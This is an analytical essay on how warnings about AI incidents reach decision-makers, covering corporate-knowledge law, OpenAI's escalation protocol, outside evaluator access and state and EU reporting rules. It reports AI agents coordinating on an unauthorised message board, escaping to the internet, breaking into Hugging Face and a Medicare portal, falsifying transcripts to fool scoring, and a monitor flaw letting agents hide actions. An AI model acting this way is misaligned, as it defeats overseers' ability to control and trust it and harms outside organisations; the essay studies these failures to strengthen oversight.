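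Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the case without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community as a whole. He ordered it to pay $567m. Hay and colleagues report that he also ordered Meta to keep children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using them for sexual conversations involving a child. For one of his findings on chatbots, he relied on an expert on online child exploitation who testified about how people could misuse them, not on the messages about Zuckerberg. A company can create a public nuisance whether or not its chief executive received a particular warning.

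Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the nuisance ruling. The judge set no deadline for the new safeguards (PBS News, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" and wanted Meta to pay in the meantime (KANW, 2026). By early December no appeal court appeared to have ruled. In October a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25bn in a separate case about the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and Facebook users' data.

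### How to judge a leaked record

A leaked document may be a forgery. The best evidence that it is genuine is confirmation from the company, especially when the company has reason to regret confirming it, as Meta did. Without confirmation, a reporter can compare the document with known events or ask several people who received it independently. A company that complains of "inaccuracies" in a story has not necessarily denied that the document is real.

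A genuine document can still be incomplete, because it may be a draft that managers later rejected or one e-mail from a long exchange. The leaked Meta rules included a statement that they did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. This clarifies that staff used the rules to decide which answers to tolerate, though it doesn't make the passage about children acceptable.

The person who leaks a document also decides what to leave out. An employee who believes that managers ignored a danger may pass on the warning without the reply that answered it. Lawyers select documents too, but their opponents can see the rest. Meta had its own files, so it could support its charge of cherry-picking by producing messages that changed the meaning of those in the filing. Newspaper readers usually can't check a leak this way, so a reporter who has seen only selected messages should say so.

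The last problem is that receiving a message doesn't prove that the recipient understood it. A name on a distribution list shows only that somebody sent that person the message. An access log may show that the recipient opened it, but a reply is better evidence. Davis's answer to Sinha shows that she understood the objection, because she gave her own reason for it. The OpenAI executives' reply about the release schedule, if reported accurately, is the same kind of evidence. Approval of a 200-page document is much weaker evidence that the reviewers understood one passage in it.

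### When the law treats a company as knowing something

Actual knowledge means that a person was aware of the fact. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what an employee learns on the job, at least when handling that kind of information is part of the employee's duties. The company can therefore know about a violation before its chief executive does. A jury can infer awareness from a reply, a meeting or an attempt to hide the fact, even without a confession.

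Wilful blindness applies to people who arrange not to know. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a company that had bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. The company then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court treated this as equivalent to knowledge because it met two conditions:

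1. The person believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

Carelessness meets neither condition. A manager who knows of a serious risk and does nothing may be reckless, but this test requires more than recklessness. Although *Global-Tech* was a patent case, the court took the idea from criminal law, and lower courts have since used its two conditions in criminal cases.

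Under the collective knowledge doctrine, courts go further and add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told jurors that if different employees knew different parts of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The appeal court approved, reasoning that a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing information among its staff. But the crime also required a wilful failure to report, and the court found evidence of that in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

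Later courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge in this way. In 2004 a federal appeal court held in *Southland v. INSpire*, a securities fraud case, that the relevant state of mind was generally that of the officials who made or approved a statement, not the combined knowledge of all employees. In 2010 another federal appeal court threw out a verdict that the contractor SAIC had defrauded the government, because the jury had been allowed to combine innocent employees' knowledge into a guilty state of mind. The same year, Massachusetts's highest court refused to combine several employees' conduct and knowledge to support a manslaughter charge against a nursing home company.

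A federal judge in California was more willing to combine employees' knowledge in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety after a fatal explosion in 2010. He reasoned that what they collectively knew could show that a company had wilfully disregarded a legal duty to prevent violations. This argument might carry some weight against an AI developer with a legal duty to follow its safety plan, but judges elsewhere need not accept it.

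### Two engineers who each know half

Suppose a law punishes an AI company that knowingly fails to report a model's escape through a broken control. At Northlake, a hypothetical company, Priya knows that a network filter has failed but assumes no model was running. Tom sees that a model under test has downloaded a file from the internet but assumes the test allowed it. Neither tells the other, and Northlake reports nothing.

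No one at Northlake has actual knowledge of the escape. Nobody is wilfully blind either, because neither engineer suspects an escape, let alone avoids finding out. Under the approach in *Bank of New England*, Northlake knows both facts. Prosecutors would still have to prove any further intent the law required, and a court that followed the SAIC decision would probably refuse to combine the engineers' knowledge.

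Adding a manager, Lena, changes the answers.

| What happens at Northlake | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Collective knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya and Tom each know one fact | No | No | Yes |
| Both write to Lena, who is overworked and opens neither message | No | No | Yes |
| Lena reads both messages and realises that the model escaped | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Priya tells Lena about the filter; Lena thinks an escape very likely and forbids staff to check the logs | No | Yes | Yes |

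The second and fourth cases could leave the same gap in the official record, because nobody in either case writes down that a model escaped. They differ in Lena's order not to check the logs. If she gave it by phone, testimony might be the only evidence of it. If the invented law instead covered what a company "should have known", Northlake could be liable in all four cases, provided a reasonable reporting system would have brought the two facts together.

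A monitoring program that recorded both facts without alerting anyone would not change the first two columns, because those tests depend on what people believed.

By OpenAI's own account, a single team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, so knowledge was less neatly divided there than between Priya and Tom. A court could therefore find that OpenAI had actual knowledge of some violations without combining what different teams knew. But nobody is known to have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, so combining every employee's knowledge would not show that OpenAI foresaw it.

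## Rules meant to make warnings reach someone who can stop the system

A court usually takes years after the harm to decide what a company knew. Since the Hugging Face breach, developers and governments have turned to rules meant to work within minutes or days by requiring someone to pass on a warning or stop the system. Most of these rules fix only one of the steps between an alert and disclosure.

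### What OpenAI had in place by late August

OpenAI described its new escalation protocol in the technical report of 26 August 2026. The report listed the measures under "Changes made", but staff were still designing several of them.

| Step | Measure | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Chain-of-thought monitors on frontier training runs, evaluations and internal coding | Running; OpenAI was extending them to every workload where a model can use tools |
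| Understood | Severity levels that define which behaviour staff must escalate | In development |
| Passed on | Notice to staff within 30 minutes, and pages at any hour for the worst alerts | Running, with 30 minutes as a goal |
| Acted on | A pause if the teams paged cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force as an expectation |
| Acted on | An automatic stop when nobody answers a page | In development |
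| Acted on | Clear decision rights to pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Promised |

The severity levels would have made the most difference on 27 June, when responders found the agents' message board and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives unauthorised coordination between agents as an example of behaviour the levels should cover. Such a rule would have required the responders to escalate the case even if they thought it harmless.

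The plan also promises to settle who may approve a restart, but it doesn't say whether that person must first understand the agents' behaviour. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without understanding that behaviour.

### The protocol's first known failure

When an agent in a training run reached the internet on 20 September, a responder saw the alert promptly, so detection and reporting worked well. The run should then have paused within about half an hour.

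IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's complaint, which alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Other press coverage puts it at two and a half hours. No court has tested the complaint, but by either figure the run lasted at least an hour and a half longer than OpenAI's rule allowed.

The automatic stop failed, and so did the decision about who should end the run. OpenAI had listed both as unfinished a month earlier. Faster alerts had only moved the delay to a later step. A person or an automated system must still decide to use OpenAI's central stop switch.

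Outside organisations also run risky tests on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees on stop conditions with them and how they notify it of incidents.

### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can notice safety violations that a company's staff have missed, and can pass on warnings that managers have stopped. Both depend on what the evaluator is allowed to read and publish.

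Anthropic's agreement with METR goes furthest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

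The exclusion of privileged material could matter most after a serious incident, because companies often have lawyers run the investigation. METR may then be unable to read the best account of who knew what, though it could still see the original alerts and messages if Anthropic doesn't treat them as privileged.

METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Readers can therefore tell little about an evaluator's independence from its name on a report unless they know the terms it worked under.

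OpenAI gave outside researchers less access in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, separate from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and required the devices they used to stay on its premises.

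The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Rules about who must respond to an alert don't help if an agent can prevent the alert. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work.

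OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood let OpenAI redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose those redactions. METR had been able to disclose more about redactions in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report opens by stating that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI had a sound reason to withhold details of a working method for evading its monitors, but that doesn't explain why the evaluators could not disclose that they had left something out.

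The November agreements improve on this in some ways. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that the group may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Another research group, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

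Critics think the terms still leave OpenAI too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff Apollo may question. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

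OpenAI's power to choose the interviewees is the greater weakness for anyone tracing a warning. Evaluators can study models without choosing whom they interview, but to learn why no one acted on an alert, they have to speak to the person who received it. The published terms also don't appear to let any evaluator stop a run. Evaluators can report their findings to the company or the public, but management decides whether to stop.

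These arrangements are mostly voluntary, and the companies can end them. Illinois has begun to change that with what KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first US law to require outside safety auditors.

### What developers must report to governments

California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500m, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable public authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

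Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, wrote that reportable incidents include cases in which a model behaves deceptively. The definition is much narrower than that. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
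- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Most safety violations in near-deployed systems injure nobody and fall far short of the act's threshold for a catastrophe, so they could qualify only under the clause on deception.

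SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. An incident report must state whether internal use was involved, and large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that such use poses. If OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule into the safety plan that the act requires it to follow, breaking the rule could also violate the act.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined safety incidents more broadly. Its definition included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, if either gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's.

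The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The act defines such incidents by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the code of practice that OpenAI signed, a developer has two days after learning of its model's involvement to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

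Australia was still discussing mandatory reporting when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it in October. The country's existing data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it, so a new rule would have to require the developer to do so.

### Would the 2026 breaches have counted?

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Each report would have been due on the date below if the event met the definition.

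| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, 15 days) | Arguable; 4 August | Probably not; 27 August |
| RAISE Act (New York, 72 hours), had it been in force | Arguable; 23 July | Probably not; 15 August |
| EU code (AI Office, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach) | Probably; 25 July | Unclear; 17 August |
| Australia | No AI reporting duty | No AI reporting duty |

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, so whether California's rules cover it depends on the clause about deception. METR found that some agents had falsified their transcripts to fool the scoring software. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that the falsification was ordinary cheating with no bearing on catastrophic risk. A regulator could reasonably answer that hundreds of agents broke into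 another company while cheating.

The European case is stronger because the code names cybersecurity breaches directly. The act may not cover the prototype that most of the agents ran on, since OpenAI never meant to release it, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

The Medicare breach fits none of the three rules well. The agent got past an Australian agency's blocks, not OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The model was also unreleased, which weakens the case for applying the European rule. Even if all three rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to report only to authorities in California, New York and the European Union. None of the rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered, so Services Australia would have had to rely on a foreign regulator to pass the news on.

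These rules would also not have covered the signs that came early enough to prevent the July breach, because the sighting in May and the alert in June harmed nobody outside OpenAI. New York's original definition comes closest, because the takeover of an internal server that OpenAI discovered on 5 July was arguably a critical failure of controls. A report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The state could hardly have intervened in time, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and why the tests were running again.

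California's suit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so the state doesn't have to prove a critical safety incident. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

The penalties could be small. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total at most $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state has also asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Such an order could in principle make an escalation rule binding.

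### Could Congress override the state laws?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to Jacobs, Senator Ted Cruz then promised to try again, calling a patchwork of state rules "cataclysmic". In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he cannot repeal them by executive order.

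The House proposal to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois had apparently not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January. New York's reporting duty is therefore still due to begin on schedule. Developers now face different deadlines for reporting the same event, so a single federal rule could be an improvement if it covered near misses and required notice to affected organisations. If it only removed the state duties, regulators would hear less than they do today.

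### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has half a century of experience with reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient, and it removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this doesn't cover crimes,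 accidents or repeated violations.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that pilots trust the reporting system. The total doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, because people choose what to report and airlines adopted many other safety measures over the same years.

Denmark offers better evidence that protection affects what people report. In 2001 its parliament made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic service, wrote in 2003 that it received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Nearly all incidents had previously gone unreported. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

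A similar system for AI could have circulated a description of the agents' message board to other developers in June. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same routes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a few technical details may be enough to identify one. The scheme would also need to protect responders who admit to having misjudged an alert, because whistleblower laws mainly help people who accuse someone else.

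### The right to stop a production line

At Toyota's factories, any assembly worker who notices a problem can pull a cord. This sets off a light and a chime to call the team leader, while the line keeps moving until the vehicle reaches the end of the work station. If the leader hasn't cleared the problem by then, the line stops.

According to Kazuhiro Mishina's early-1990s Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Because most pulls didn't stop the line, workers could ask for help without being sure that the problem was serious. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work likewise continues while someone checks the alert, and stops if nobody can clear it.

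Results from a factory in Fremont, California, are encouraging but hard to interpret. General Motors closed the plant, then reopened it with Toyota in 1984 and rehired many of the same workers. Paul Adler reported in 1993 that productivity had more than doubled and that absenteeism had fallen from over 20% to 3–4%. The new managers had also changed the training, work organisation and promises about job security, so nobody can credit the cord alone. The job security may well have helped workers to use it.

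An AI responder has a harder job in one respect, because an agent's escape may look like normal activity until an expert has read the logs, whereas anyone beside a car can see a badly fitted door. But engineers can often resume a training run from a saved copy, so a short pause may waste little completed work. A company gives up this advantage if it records every pause as lost time against the responder's team.

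### False alarms and tired responders

The more alerts a company investigates, the more time its staff spend on harmless ones. Suppose monitors check 100,000 agent sessions a day and ten contain a real violation. The monitors catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless sessions, which produces about 100 false alarms. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or 8%, are real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, responders need about 55 hours of staff time a day. If the monitors wrongly flagged one in every hundred harmless sessions, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real.

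People who see such odds learn to dismiss alerts. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of its drug safety warnings. Many of those overrides were justified, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important warning.

Under OpenAI's rule, a responder who remains unsure whether an alert is false has to halt a colleague's work, perhaps at three in the morning. This creates a temptation to call the alert false, and over time responders may do so when they only think the activity is probably fine. The company could watch for this by having someone else re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts, as it already does for activity that its first software screen clears.

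Limiting pages to severe alerts would also protect responders' attention, as OpenAI intends. But somebody must decide in advance what is severe, and the message board might not have qualified before July.

### Written records and the incentive not to look

Reporting deadlines can affect what employees write. If the word "escape" in a ticket triggers a 15-day reporting deadline, staff have a reason to write "network anomaly" or to phone instead. That leaves a poorer record for the people who have to recognise the next incident.

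SB 53 slightly reduces the pressure on developers to keep their tickets vague, because only officials with a specific need to know may read the reports on internal use. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These annual reports could let the public learn how often incidents happen without adding to that pressure.

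A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason to discover less. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records it could have left alone, and then faced weeks of criticism for taking so long. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint contrasts the 27 incidents OpenAI had made public with the more than 80 it had described to investigators. That gap is fair to criticize, but a competitor that had never searched would know of fewer incidents and might not have been sued.

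New York has tried to limit this by starting the reporting deadline when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't put off reporting until it reaches a final conclusion. But a developer that never reads its logs still learns nothing. Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring developers to monitor every run in which a model can use tools, keep the logs for a fixed period, and let an outside evaluator search a random sample. Regulators could also treat an incident more leniently if the developer found and reported it promptly than if a victim or a journalist found it first.
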